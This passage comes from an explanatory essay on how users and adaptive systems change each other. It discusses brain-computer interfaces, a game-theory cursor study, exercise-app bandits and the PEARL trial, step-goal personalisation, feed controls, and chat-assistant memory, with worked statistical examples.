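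The designers were adapting as well. The game needed a third command, a slide, but a decoder for three kinds of imagined movement worked badly. At first Pilot 1 made the figure slide by giving no command for a while. Following his suggestions, the researchers then let him slide by giving the two existing commands in quick succession. While he was switching between the methods, his last ten races with the old one averaged 130.1 seconds and his first ten with the new one averaged 112.4. His total improvement over training was about 23 seconds, so the new controls may account for much of it. His brain signals became clearer over time only with the final method.

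At the competition, Pilot 1 set the record of 90 seconds in the qualifier. In the final, hours later, he took 190 seconds, longer than the figure would have taken with no commands. His brain pattern for imagined hand movements had disappeared. Pilot 2, who had been slower but steadier in training, won gold in 125 seconds.

Perdikis and colleagues credit their victory to mutual learning. They treat the other teams as a rough control group because those teams had concentrated on machine learning and recalibrated often. The comparison is weak because only six of the ten competing teams answered the questionnaire about training, and the teams differed in their pilots and equipment as well as their methods. The study also had only two pilots and no comparison group, so it can't show that a decoder with more frequent updates would have done worse. It does provide evidence that users can improve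 their signals over months while the decoder changes little, although unwanted commands still occurred on about 70% of track segments in the last sessions.

### How the machine's learning rate changed the outcome

An experiment with a simpler task varied the machine's speed directly. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked 20 people to move a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as small as possible. The height of the bar depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a hidden number, m, which the machine controlled. The machine was minimising a cost of its own:

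½m² + h² − hm

For any h, it does best by setting m equal to h. It moved towards that value in steps:

new m = m − α(m − h)

The machine's learning rate is α. At α = 0 the machine keeps m at −0.2, and at α = 1 it copies the person immediately. Each participant completed two 40-second trials at each of seven learning rates, in random order.

With the slowest machine, people settled near −0.2, the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. With the fastest, they settled near +0.2, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side leads, taking into account how the other will respond. Calculated from the formulas, the person's cost is 0.144 in the first case and 0.080 in the second, while the machine's is 0.020 in both.

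The difference comes from what a person sees when she experiments. Suppose the cursor and the machine are both at −0.2 and she moves a little to the right. If the machine stays still, the bar gets taller, so she goes back. If it follows at once, the bar gets shorter, and she keeps going until she reaches +0.2. A machine that learns slowly can keep her from discovering this. At α = 0.003, a machine that updated 60 times a second would take almost four seconds to close half the gap, and by then she might have stopped moving right.

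The fast machine helps its user here because it always follows one simple rule, copying the person, and she can learn the consequences within seconds. A fast decoder can hinder its user because retraining it every day changes the rule. For a designer, the machine's speed may matter less than whether its way of responding stays the same long enough for the user to learn it.

In two further experiments, each with 20 new participants, the machine changed its rule between trials. In one, it estimated how people responded to it and chose its best rule given that estimate. This moved the pair towards an outcome better for the person and worse for the machine. In the other, it tried slightly different rules of the form m = L × h and adjusted L in whichever direction lowered its own cost. People's cursors moved towards zero, the machine's ideal position, although every participant was still trying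 to shrink the bar. At L = 5/11, the bar is shortest when the cursor is at zero, so a person who makes the bar as short as possible also puts the cursor at the machine's ideal position. The machine found this value of L from people's actions, without learning the formula for the bar.

These games lasted 10 to 14 minutes in total, and the researchers told people what to minimise. The results show that how a machine learns can determine the outcome that it and a person reach, but they don't show how a skill develops over months.

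Burden has since worked with Amy Orsborn, who led the 2014 monkey study, on applying game theory to real neural interfaces. *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, by Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, models the user and the decoder as two learners. In their experiment, which Gillam (2026) describes in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, people tensed their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a target while the decoder adapted to them. The researchers used the model to predict how changes to the algorithm would affect performance and to show how an interface could nudge its user towards different behaviour. Burden suggests using such nudges in rehabilitation to draw out movements that a therapist would find hard to explain.

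### Predictive text and prompts

With language tools, the user and the tool also both learn, but the user's skill is in choosing words. Arnold and colleagues found that word suggestions made people's writing shorter and more predictable, which can be read as people adjusting to the tool. Accepting the suggested "dog" takes one tap, while typing "terrier" takes seven. If the keyboard then retrains on what the user wrote, it will assign "dog" an even higher probability.

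The finding concerns text people wrote while they could see the suggestions, so we can't tell from it whether their writing changes permanently. To find out, a researcher would have to switch the suggestions off after several months and compare these people's writing with that of a group who never had them.

People who write prompts for an image model learn by trial and error which wording produces the pictures they want, and then the company replaces the model. Suppose an illustrator's prompts give a usable picture on 40 tries out of 100. With the new model, the same prompts succeed 50 times, and after a week of rewriting them she gets 65. If the company compares only the 40 with the 65, it will credit the new model with the whole gain, although 15 of the 25 points depended on her rewriting.

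Running the illustrator's new prompts on the old model would show what kind of skill she has acquired. If they succeed there 55 times, she has become better at writing prompts in general. If they succeed only 40 times, what she learned is specific to the new model, and she may have to start again at the next upgrade. The company could spare users this work by rewriting their prompts automatically, but the model would then receive different words from the ones she typed, which would make it harder for her to learn from the results.

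## Modelling the expected result in each context instead of the user's choices

One way to limit the moving target problem is to use an outcome-based user model, which estimates the result to expect in each context. Ontañón and Zhu tried this in their exercise app, which estimated how much a user would walk after seeing each set of profiles. A choice-based model would have relied on which profiles she chose to open.

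Suppose a user always opens the profile closest to her own step count, and walks slightly more when the app shows her more active people:

| Set shown | Profile she opens | What her pick suggests | Average steps that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | 10% below her own steps | She prefers downward comparison | 6,000 |
| Mixed | 10% below or 10% above | No clear preference | 6,100 |
| Upward | 10% above her own steps | She prefers upward comparison | 6,200 |

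The profiles she picks depend on which set the app shows her. After a week of Downward sets, a choice-based model would class her as a downward comparer, and an app that relied on it would keep showing her that set, even though she walks least after seeing it. The step averages don't have this flaw. If she averages 6,000 steps a day with the Downward set, that is the right figure for that set, whichever profiles she opened and however rarely the app shows her the other two sets.

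A film service could use the same approach. If a subscriber watches eight hours a week when the menu offers only science fiction and eleven when it is varied, the service can tell that the narrow menu holds her interest less well.

An outcome-based model also works without inferring what a user meant by an action. Zhu and Ontañón describe a player who got lost in one area of *Silent Hill: Shattered Memories*, a horror game that adapts to its players. The game treated the time he spent there as a choice to stay, and gave him more of the same kind of content. If it had instead compared how long people kept playing after each kind of content, it could have adapted without interpreting his wandering.

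This approach has drawbacks. The exercise app had only three contexts, but a film service that fills ten places from thousands of titles has far more possible menus than anyone could see, so it can't measure the result of each one. An outcome-based model also doesn't explain its results. If the designers added a fourth set with profiles 80% above the user's own steps, they couldn't predict its result from the averages for the first three, but they might be able to with a good theory of her preferences.

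Measuring outcomes also does not prevent every self-reinforcing loop, because an app that never explores can still abandon a good set after a few unlucky days.

### How the exercise app scored each day

After each day, the bandit turned the user's steps and motivation into a reward, which it used to update its estimates and pick the next set. Gray and colleagues give the formula:

r = ½ × [(s − μₛ)/σₛ + (m − μₘ)/σₘ]

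Here s is her step count for the day and m is her motivation, on the five-point scale, after she looks at the profiles. The averages μ and standard deviations σ come from all her earlier data. Dividing by σ puts steps and motivation on the same scale, so steps don't dominate just because they run into the thousands.

Suppose she has averaged 6,000 steps with a standard deviation of 2,000, and a motivation of 3 with a standard deviation of 1. A day with 7,000 steps and a motivation of 4 scores 0.5 for steps and 1 for motivation. The reward is the average of these two scores, 0.75, and the formula does not include which profile she opened.

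Zhu and colleagues describe the same reward slightly differently, as the change in motivation from before to after the session instead of the final rating. If a user arrives in a good mood and rates her motivation 5 both before and after, the formula above gives the day's set a high score even though her motivation didn't change, while a formula based on the change gives it no credit.

The formula compares each day with the user's own past, which is awkward for an app meant to change her. Suppose the Upward set permanently raises her from 6,000 steps a day to 7,000. The first 7,000-step day scores 0.5 for steps, but as such days accumulate, her average approaches 7,000 and the score approaches zero. The set would gradually stop getting credit for a lasting improvement.

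### When a context stops working

An outcome-based model can also go out of date. If the app correctly finds that the Upward set is best for the user in the table and shows it for 40 days, she may get used to seeing people who walk more than she does. If her average on Upward days then falls to 5,900, the Mixed set, at 6,100, would be better.

If the app scores each set by its plain average, the 40 good days still count. After n days at the new level, the average for Upward is

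(40 × 6,200 + n × 5,900) / (40 + n)

This equals 6,100 when n is 20, so Upward only drops below Mixed after 21 days. In general, if the app has used a set for N days at an average of a, the next-best set averages b, and the first set falls to c, the two draw level after

N × (a − b) / (b − c) days

The delay grows with the time the model was right. After a year of good Upward days, the app would need another 183 days to switch. The app also takes longer to switch after a smaller fall. If Upward fell only to 6,050, the switch would take 81 days instead of 21. The total loss is roughly 4,000 steps in both cases, because the new shortfall has to cancel the whole lead Upward built up in its first 40 days.

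Chance, which the calculation leaves out, makes the problem worse. If the user's daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,000, a 40-day average has a standard error of about 316 steps, three times Upward's original lead over Mixed. A real app might switch much earlier or later by chance alone.

Switching brings another problem, because the app's average for Mixed comes from before the 40 days of Upward. If those weeks made her tired of comparisons in general, Mixed might now give 5,800 steps, and the app has no recent data to show it. Upward may recover once she has had a break from it, but its recorded average will stay at about 6,097 until the app tries it again. Each average describes how she responded to a set when she saw it, so the remedy removes the model's dependence on the menu but not on the user's history.

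For the trial's bandit, Gray and colleagues predicted each day's result by linear regression instead of using plain averages. The regression used the set on offer and the steps and motivation of the preceding days. *Regression Oracles and Exploration Strategies for Short-Horizon Multi-Armed Bandits* (Gray, Zhu and Ontañón, 2021) describes a similar method in more detail. Its equation uses the rewards of the last seven days and a code number (2, 1 or 0) for each option.

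This helps with some outside changes. If winter takes 300 steps off every day, the recent step counts lower the forecasts for all three options, and the best option still has the highest forecast. But it may do worse than a plain average when only one option, such as Upward, loses its effect. By then the user's recent days have all been Upward days, and her lower step counts reduce all three forecasts equally, so Upward can keep its lead from the first few days.

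Coding the options as 2, 1 and 0 also means the equation never ranks the middle option first, because a straight line is always highest at one end. If the exercise app coded its sets this way, that alone could explain why the bandit hardly ever showed Mixed. Zhu and colleagues describe the sets as unrelated options, which suggests a different coding, but neither they nor Gray and colleagues say which one they used.

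### Simulated players who never changed

Before the trial, Gray and colleagues compared algorithms on simulated players, in some cases over 50 million simulated three-week studies. Each player's steps came from a distribution fitted to real Fitbit data. Two numbers described how she responded to comparisons: u for upward and d for downward. If she would otherwise have walked s′ steps and looked at a profile with c steps, she walked

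s′ + u × (c − s′) after an upward comparison, or s′ + d × (s′ − c) after a downward one.

Every simulated player had u = 0.3 and d = 0.6, so a player who would otherwise have walked 6,000 steps walked 6,450 after seeing a profile with 7,500 steps and 6,900 after seeing one with 4,500. The Downward set was best for her on day 1 and still best on day 21.

These simulations tested how quickly an algorithm could find an answer that never changed, so coping well with habituation gave an algorithm no advantage. They did not test personalisation either, since all the players had the same preferences. A designer who knew u and d could have shown everyone the Downward set and done better than every algorithm. Gray and colleagues left estimating realistic values for u and d to future work.

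Learning was slow even under these conditions. In the later simulations by Gray, Zhu and Ontañón, the three options changed a player's steps by −10%, 0 and +10% on average, and the algorithms ran for 70 days. In the simpler of their two simulators, picking at random would give about 8,680 steps a day and always picking the best option would give about 9,548. The best algorithm averaged 9,087, a little under half of the possible gain over random picking.

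Gray and colleagues acknowledge that real people violate the assumptions of a bandit problem. They still used a bandit algorithm because one that also tracked the user's state would have more to estimate, and a study lasting a few weeks provides little data. They decided against giving older days less weight for the same reason.

Later simulators include users who change. *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (2023) describes one in which each user has a level of habituation and a risk of disengaging, both between 0 and 1. A higher risk has no immediate effect on the reward, but when it reaches 1 the user abandons the app and the simulation ends. *StepCountJITAI* (2024) builds on this simulator and lets researchers adjust how fast both numbers rise and fall. At the default settings, three increases in risk in a row are enough to make a new user quit.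 An algorithm that considers only today's steps could therefore do well with Gray and colleagues' players but cause these users to quit.

### The PEARL trial

The largest test of an outcome-based model in this field is PEARL, a 60-day trial that Google researchers published in November 2026 as *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026). They randomised 13,463 American Fitbit users who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and did not pay them to take part. Earlier trials of this kind had typically enrolled between 13 and 220 people.

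The control group got no messages from the study. The other three groups got one a day, from the same bank of about 155. The messages covered six themes, such as planning, ability and the benefits of exercise, and arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., which gave twelve combinations of theme and time. The groups differed in how the system chose among them:

- In the random group, it picked a theme and a time at random.
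- In the fixed group, it used a survey that participants had filled in at the start. The more of an obstacle something seemed to be for a person, the more often she got messages about it. Someone who scored 2 out of 5 on planning and 4 on ability had "barrier scores" of 3 and 1, so she got planning messages three times as often as ability messages.
- In the learning group, a bandit chose the combination that it expected to increase her steps most, given what it knew about her and her recent activity.

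The bandit's reward was the number of steps in the 24 hours after a message, compared with the user's own average before the study:

r = (steps in the next 24 hours − usual steps) / usual steps

If a user who normally walked 5,000 steps walked 5,500 after a message, the reward was 0.1. The published description of how often the bandit explored is inconsistent. An earlier version of the paper, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), implies that the bandit followed its own recommendation 70 or 80% of the time and picked at random otherwise.

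The analysis covered 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomised. The others withdrew, recorded too few days of steps or turned out not to meet the entry criteria. These are the average daily steps:

| Group | People | Month before | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,813 | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random | 1,902 | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Fixed | 2,003 | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
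| Learning | 1,993 | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

Even the control group walked 390 steps more in the first month. Joining a study may have encouraged people, and so may the warmer weather, since the trial ran from late winter into summer.

Lee and colleagues estimate that the learning group gained 296 more daily steps than the control group in month 1 and 210 more in month 2, both significant differences (and slightly larger than the raw averages imply). But the control group got no messages, so this comparison can't show whether learning from results was better than choosing messages another way. The random group is the better comparison because it got as many messages from the same bank.

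In month 1, the learning group gained 218 more steps than the random group (p = 0.005) and 238 more than the fixed group (p = 0.002). But the researchers had chosen month 2 for their main test, and by then the advantage was 147 steps over the random group and 135 over the fixed group. Neither difference was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p about 0.2 for both). Based on the published standard error, the month 2 advantage over random messages plausibly lies between −15 and +309 steps. The trial gives fairly good evidence that the bandit helped at first, but it doesn't establish how much of that help remained.

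### Why the survey did not help

The fixed group did no better than the random group. The estimated difference was 20 steps in favour of random messages in month 1, and 12 steps in favour of the survey in month 2. Lee and colleagues conclude that a policy set at the start adapts poorly to changes in people's needs and circumstances.

The timing doesn't support this explanation very well. If the survey answers had been useful at first and then gone out of date, the fixed group should have started ahead of the random group and lost its lead. It had no lead in the first month. More likely, the survey was never a good guide to which messages would work.

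Lee and colleagues report a problem that fits this reading. The fixed group got more messages about physical surroundings than the other groups, and participants rated these messages lowest of any theme (79% positive, compared with 90% for messages about ability). Participants commented that the messages wrongly assumed they had pavements or stairs nearby. A woman who says her neighbourhood is bad for walking is describing a real obstacle, which a message suggesting a walk there won't remove.

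The comparison therefore shows that an outcome-based model can do better than a questionnaire, at least for a month. PEARL did not include a choice-based model. Participants could rate messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the bandit had access to these ratings but relied more on other information.

### Whether the effect faded

Lee and colleagues suggest that the learning group's advantage shrank because the reward measured steps over the next 24 hours but not whether users stayed interested. A message that got a user walking that day but made her more likely to ignore the next ten would have counted as a success. The researchers recommend a reward that also measures long-term habits.

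The argument is sound, but the drop from 296 to 210 steps could easily be chance. In a model of the day-by-day data, the learning group's advantage over the control group shrank by 0.6 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 2.2 (p = 0.70). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the bandit learned from all its users together, so their results were not independent.

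There is also little sign that the bandit tired its users. It sent more messages about ability than the random policy did, and these were the most popular kind. In the exit survey, 78% of respondents in the learning group would recommend the messages to friends or family, compared with 74% in the random group and 71% in the fixed group. But most participants did not answer the survey, and the main analysis of steps left out people who had stopped wearing their Fitbits. Anyone who gave up because the messages irritated them would therefore be missing from the figures that should show this irritation.

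### Induced change in PEARL

Even a clear decline would not have shown that the messages had changed how people responded, because the novelty of the study might have worn off or the bandit might have been choosing worse messages. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could have used the same test as the film service, ending the trial with a few weeks of random messages for all three message groups and comparing their responses. Another group could have kept the bandit's policy from the end of month 1, to show whether continued learning made any difference.

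The way the bandit learned also made induced change hard to detect. Each week, the researchers retrained it on all the data collected so far from everyone in the group. People joined over several months, so the data mixed the reactions of newcomers with those of people who had already received 50 messages. The bandit's listed inputs did not include how long someone had been in the study. They included each person's steps, ratings and messages from the past week, which might show that someone was losing interest. But the bandit could not directly learn that a theme works in the first week and not in the eighth.

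The bandit's predictions depended most on a user's walking pattern before the study, her weight and her age. The most influential fact about her recent behaviour was the previous day's step count. The bandit seems to have worked largely by learning which messages suit which kinds of people, which is a reasonable way to personalise with only 60 days per person. Such a model is also less exposed to the moving target problem, because messages don't change a user's age or past walking, though her reaction to the messages can still change.

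The random group's messages did not depend on the user's behaviour, so changes in their effect over time should be simpler to interpret. The group's difference from the control group did not shrink detectably over the 60 days, but random messages had no clear effect on steps in the first place, so there was little effect to wear off.

### Counting later effects in the reward

The kind of reward Lee and colleagues recommend, one that includes later effects, can be hard to learn from. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed such a reward for ADAPT, a trial with 150 heart patients in rehabilitation. For about half of the patients, an algorithm decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest some activity. It is meant to improve how they feel about being active over 36 weeks, which they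 report in a weekly survey.

In their design, a suggestion can do good and harm at the same time. It may get a patient moving, so that she enjoys exercise more by the end of the week. It may also be one suggestion too many, so that she finds the app less useful, pays less attention to it and benefits less from later suggestions. The harm takes at least a week longer than the benefit to affect how she feels about exercise.

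The algorithm therefore has to work out which of twelve decisions were responsible for one weekly answer, and which earlier weeks contributed to it. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of helping it. One was to add a term to each week's reward that goes up when the patient finds the app more useful and down when she finds it less so:

reward = her feelings about exercise next week + γ × perceived usefulness next week − perceived usefulness this week

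γ sets how much weight the algorithm gives to future results. At 0.9, a result ten weeks later counts for about 35% as much as one now. The extra terms largely cancel out over many weeks, so they don't change which policy is best in the long run. They are meant to give the algorithm an earlier sign that it is annoying the patient.

Liu and colleagues tested the designs on simulated patients based on 28 participants in an earlier trial. Unlike Gray and colleagues' players, these patients could lose interest in the app. A version with γ at 0.5, which gave almost no weight to anything more than two weeks ahead, did worse than the same version at 0.9. But even at 0.9, the standard algorithm did no better than tossing a coin to decide whether to send each suggestion, with or without the added term for perceived usefulness.

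The only design that did better than a coin flip kept the extra term and also used what happened after each suggestion, such as the patient's steps over the next four hours, to divide the weekly result among the twelve decisions. The gain was clear only when suggestions had a strong effect on simulated patients, and small when the effect was weak or medium. Liu and colleagues chose this design for the real trial, which they scheduled to begin in autumn 2026.

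## Neutral periods, forced exploration and settings chosen by the user

Ontañón and Zhu combined their outcome-based model with a second precaution, a neutral design that left rankings, goals and contests out of the exercise app. Many fitness apps have such features, which reward people for looking at whoever is ahead. A user who usually compares herself with less active people might start looking at more active ones just to see who is winning.

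Zhu and colleagues admit that this may have badly weakened the app, because the features they left out are known to make people more active. Their omission is one possible reason the trial found no detectable rise in steps. The researchers also made the app slower to use by hiding parts of each profile behind extra clicks, so that they could record what a user looked at. An ordinary app would have shown everything on one page.

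A neutral design also solves only part of the problem. It stops the app from pushing everyone towards upward comparison, but the bandit could still show one person only more active people for 12 days. And designers can't remove biases they haven't thought of.

### Measuring first and adapting later

Zhu and colleagues suggest that an app could stay neutral until it has a good model of the user, then unlock the motivating features of competition and goals. The main objection, which they also raise, is that preferences measured in a neutral app may not carry over to one that rewards upward comparison.

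Suppose a user of the neutral app averages 6,200 steps a day with the Upward set and 6,000 with the Downward set. The app then adds a weekly league. Her average drops to 5,800 with the Upward set, because the more active people are now rivals who are beating her, and rises to 6,300 with the Downward set, because she is winning. The app's earlier measurements were correct, but it will still use them to show her the Upward set when she now walks more with the Downward set.

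The designers could check for this by showing some users random sets again after the league opens. If the same set still works best for most of them, the measurements from the neutral phase still apply. If not, the designers have to measure again after every new feature, and a separate neutral phase is of little use.

Even if the measurements carry over, they describe the user before the app began trying to change her. They can become outdated once the app starts adapting, so it has to keep exploring from time to time to gather new evidence.

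### What exploration costs

The trial's nine days of random sets were a period of forced exploration, and they took up 43% of the 21 sessions.

For a rough estimate of the steps lost to random selection, suppose the best of three sets is worth 200 steps a day more than either of the others. A random pick is wrong two times out of three, so a random day loses about 133 steps on average. If one day in ten is random, the average loss is about 13 steps a day. If nine days out of 21 are random, the expected loss is 1,200 steps in total, or about 57 a day.

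Neither figure is large, but exploring also reveals very little about one person. If her daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,000, then after three days with each set, the best one has about a 38% chance of showing the highest average, compared with 33% for a blind guess. She would need about 800 days with each set for a 200-step difference to be twice its standard error. With one random day in ten, each set comes up at random only once a month. At that rate, exploration can eventually reveal a very large change in one user, or a small average change across thousands of users.

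Gray and colleagues tested forced exploration in their 70-day simulations. They ran six algorithms in two simulators, and had each algorithm try every option either once or four times before it could choose freely. The longer exploration raised daily steps in the final week in nine of the twelve comparisons, by up to about 70. Over the full 70 days it made little difference, with results ranging from a gain of 33 steps a day to a loss of 53. The biggest loss was for the algorithm that had otherwise done best.

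They concluded that forced exploration may not be worthwhile over periods shorter than 70 days. This seems to conflict with the use of nine random days in a 21-day trial. Gray and colleagues chose the nine-day period after simulating 21-day studies, but they don't report how it compared with shorter ones. The random days also gave both groups the same exposure before the bandit started.

Zhu and colleagues also propose exploring later on, by forcing the app to show the Mixed set every so often. This is meant for cases where the bandit is very confident but wrong, and shows only Upward sets to a user who would rather compare downward. When the app shows the Mixed set, she could at least open a less active profile.

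But a Mixed day would hardly have helped the trial's bandit, because its reward ignored which profile the user opened. Such a day would have shown how much she walked after seeing the Mixed set, but little about the Downward set, which the bandit had stopped showing. A model that learns from outcomes has to try an abandoned option again to learn about it. The Mixed set is more useful for a model that learns from choices, or from both choices and outcomes.

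For a film service, the equivalent of a Mixed day is a more varied menu. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day trial of a recommender with user controls, in which the click-through rate was 62.1% for a ranking that favoured diversity and 65.4% for the standard one. The drop is modest, but clicks don't show whether the varied menu revealed any tastes that the standard one had missed.

### When exploring changes the user

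The estimate of 13 steps a day assumes that the effect of a set ends with the day. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention is designed to influence a person, and so alters how she responds to later ones. If a bad set reduces walking by 200 steps on the day and by another 100 the day after, the average loss rises from 13 steps a day to 20. The app would also attribute the extra loss to whichever set it showed next, usually the best one, which would therefore look slightly worse than it is.

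Rare but lasting effects matter much more than the steps lost on random days. Suppose each random day carries a 1% chance that the user gets fed up and deletes the app. If one day in ten is random, about 30% of users would be gone within a year.

Exploration can also create the taste it seems to discover, as the boosted celebrity clips may have done on the short-video platform.

Exploring is safest when each trial's effect fades before the next, as is probably the case with changes to the order of search results. It is riskier with anything a person learns or gets used to. If a system kept rearranging a menu to find the best layout, it would soon be measuring how the user copes with unfamiliar layouts.

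### Goals set by users or by an algorithm

A system can ask a user what she wants instead of experimenting on her. She may know that she has changed long before her records show it, and if she controls a setting, the system doesn't have to infer it from her behaviour.

The best recent data on this come from a Dutch health app, SamenGezond, which gives everyone a default goal of 2,000 steps a day on five days a week. In *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity*, Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues (2026) analysed what happened when the app emailed 3,800 randomly chosen users to ask whether this goal suited them. Those who said no could set their own goal or let an algorithm set one for them. The algorithm sorted a person's daily step counts from the previous four weeks and used the count just below the middle as the goal, with a minimum of 2,000 and a maximum of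 8,000.

Of the 1,399 people who answered, 230 set their own goal, 236 chose the algorithm and 933 kept the default. Liu and colleagues estimate that over the next four weeks, people with their own goals gained 542 steps a day and people with the algorithm's goals gained 616. The difference was not significant (p = 0.72).

These people chose their groups, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Those who set their own goals were already walking about 48,500 steps a week, while people who ignored the email or never got it averaged under 15,000. To account for this, Liu and colleagues used propensity score matching. They used each person's age, gender, time with the app, recent steps and recent success at meeting the goal to estimate how likely they were to choose a given option. They then paired everyone who chose it with someone who had a similar score but had not answered or not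 been asked, and subtracted the change in the matched people's steps from the change in the choosers' steps. This subtraction, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as the weather.

Matching can balance only what the app recorded. Someone who answers an email about her step goal is probably paying attention to her walking that week, while her match may be about to lose interest in the app. The results for people who kept the default suggest that this matters, because they gained 251 steps a day over their own matches even though their goal hadn't changed. Liu and colleagues think the email worked as a reminder, but it could equally be that people who answer emails differ from people who don't. Either way, it seems fairer to subtract the 251, which leaves gains of about 290 steps a day for people's own goals and 365 for the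 algorithm's. Only the algorithm's group did significantly better than the people who kept the default (p = 0.02, against 0.09 for people's own goals).

The study included a randomised comparison between the 3,800 people who got the email and 2,000 who did not, but the main analysis doesn't use it. This comparison would have been a better test of whether offering people a choice of goals works. If the three estimates are right and the email had no effect on people who ignored it, the emailed group should have gained about 130 steps a day on average.

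Nor do the results show that the two kinds of goal are equally good. Given the published uncertainty, people's own goals could be better by about 340 steps a day or worse by about 490. Liu and colleagues also report that the best method depends on how active someone was beforehand:

| Activity before the study | Own goal: extra steps per day | Algorithm's goal: extra steps per day |
|---|---|---|
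| Low | 55 | 728 |
| Medium | 835 | 754 |
| High | 609 | 207 |

Their explanation is plausible. The least active people set themselves higher goals than the algorithm would have (3,730 steps versus 2,844), perhaps too high to keep up. The most active set lower goals (5,700 versus 7,061), perhaps more realistic ones. But these groups had only 48 to 131 people each. Even the largest gap in the table, among the least active, is just short of statistical significance when we test it directly, and the gap among the most active could easily be due to chance.

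The people who kept the default goal of 2,000 steps a day told the app it was "all right", though they were averaging about 5,600. Perhaps they liked a goal they could always meet. But many users will leave a setting unchanged if an app relies on them to report that it no longer fits. Only 12% of the people who got the email changed their goal, even after this direct prompt.

The study also tested each method only once. The algorithm set its goals at the start, and the data end after four weeks. If the algorithm recalculated the goals every month, a user who walked more to meet her goal would get a higher one. The study can't show whether she would then walk even more or give up.

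### Controls over feeds

Recommender systems usually let users correct recommendations, for example with a "not interested" button, rather than set goals. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's button with automated accounts. They trained an account to show interest in a topic, copied its viewing history to several new accounts, and had each copy react differently to the next 200 videos. Because the copies started with the same history, differences between their feeds could be attributed to those reactions.

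In a first test with cooking, videos on the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no personalisation, so the button works, at least for a user who presses it every time. TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, which makes it harder to find.

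Kaplan and colleagues then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. They ran this test 15 times, using cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. The topic came back in 11 runs for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 for accounts that had pressed the button.

They call this a relapse, though it isn't obviously a fault. If someone loses interest in cooking and later takes it up again, her feed should start showing her cooking videos again. The same response is harmful for someone trying to stop gambling, because she pressed "not interested" to protect herself from what she might watch later. The two viewers leave identical records, but a platform could tell them apart by asking whether "not interested" means for now or for good.

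Controls seem to work less well for real people. In a 2022 audit of YouTube, the Mozilla Foundation gave volunteers a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos. It randomly assigned them to groups in which the button sent YouTube a "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history" signal, or to a control group in which it sent nothing. Engadget reported that even the best of these controls prevented less than half of unwanted recommendations. The two audits don't contradict each other, because they covered different platforms and years and used different measures. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that real users are less persistent than the accounts in their audit and have more than one interest.

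People often make little use of such controls, but the signals they do give are informative, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. A platform therefore gets good corrections from a small and probably unusual group of users, and still has to guess what everyone else wants.

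*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) objects that most controls depend on users being able to name the change they want, when they may only sense that something is off. Someone who is bored with her feed, for example, can't easily ask for a genre she hasn't discovered.

Letting people describe what they want in their own words might help. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a film recommender that accepts requests such as "movies with inclement weather". It adds a second term to the usual score for each film:

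score = predicted engagement + w × predicted fit with the request

The weight w determines how far a request can override the user's history. Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes with this system and eight with ordinary filters for genre and decade. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with the system and 4.4 with the filters, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They liked a similar share of the films (16% and 14%), but with the system only 5% were films they had already seen, compared with 15% with the filters.

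Carroll and colleagues set w so high in this test that the request decided almost everything. The result therefore shows that film enthusiasts enjoy a good search tool, but it is weaker evidence about how to balance a request against a changing history. A standing request can also go out of date. "Never show me war films" may suit a user after a bad week and annoy her a year later, but the system will get no evidence of the change because it no longer shows her war films.

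### What a chat assistant remembers

Chat assistants have a user model that people can read. ChatGPT's memory stores short notes about a user, who can review, edit or delete them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 of these notes from 80 regular users who had donated their data. Only 4% of the notes followed a request to remember something, and only 25 of the 80 people had ever made one. ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that users had asked for 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

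These figures measure who starts a note, not how often people correct one. Dash and colleagues identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests worded differently. They judged 84% of the notes to be firmly based on what the user had said, but a note that is accurate when ChatGPT writes it can be wrong six months later.

*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) reports a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT users to review their saved memories. Of the 20 participants, 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Fourteen had saved memories to review. They found most of them accurate, but several noticed notes that were out of date or came from a one-off conversation. They could spot these errors at a glance, without any experiment, and one participant immediately decided to delete a note. An assistant could prompt this kind of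 check, for example by asking every few months whether an old note is still true.

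## Models that forget, and models that predict the user's response

In the earlier example, an exercise app kept showing the Upward set for 21 days after the set stopped being the best, because 40 good days still counted in its average. One way to shorten the delay is to forget old results. A sliding window averages only the last W of them:

estimate = (rₜ + rₜ₋₁ + … + rₜ₋W₊₁) / W

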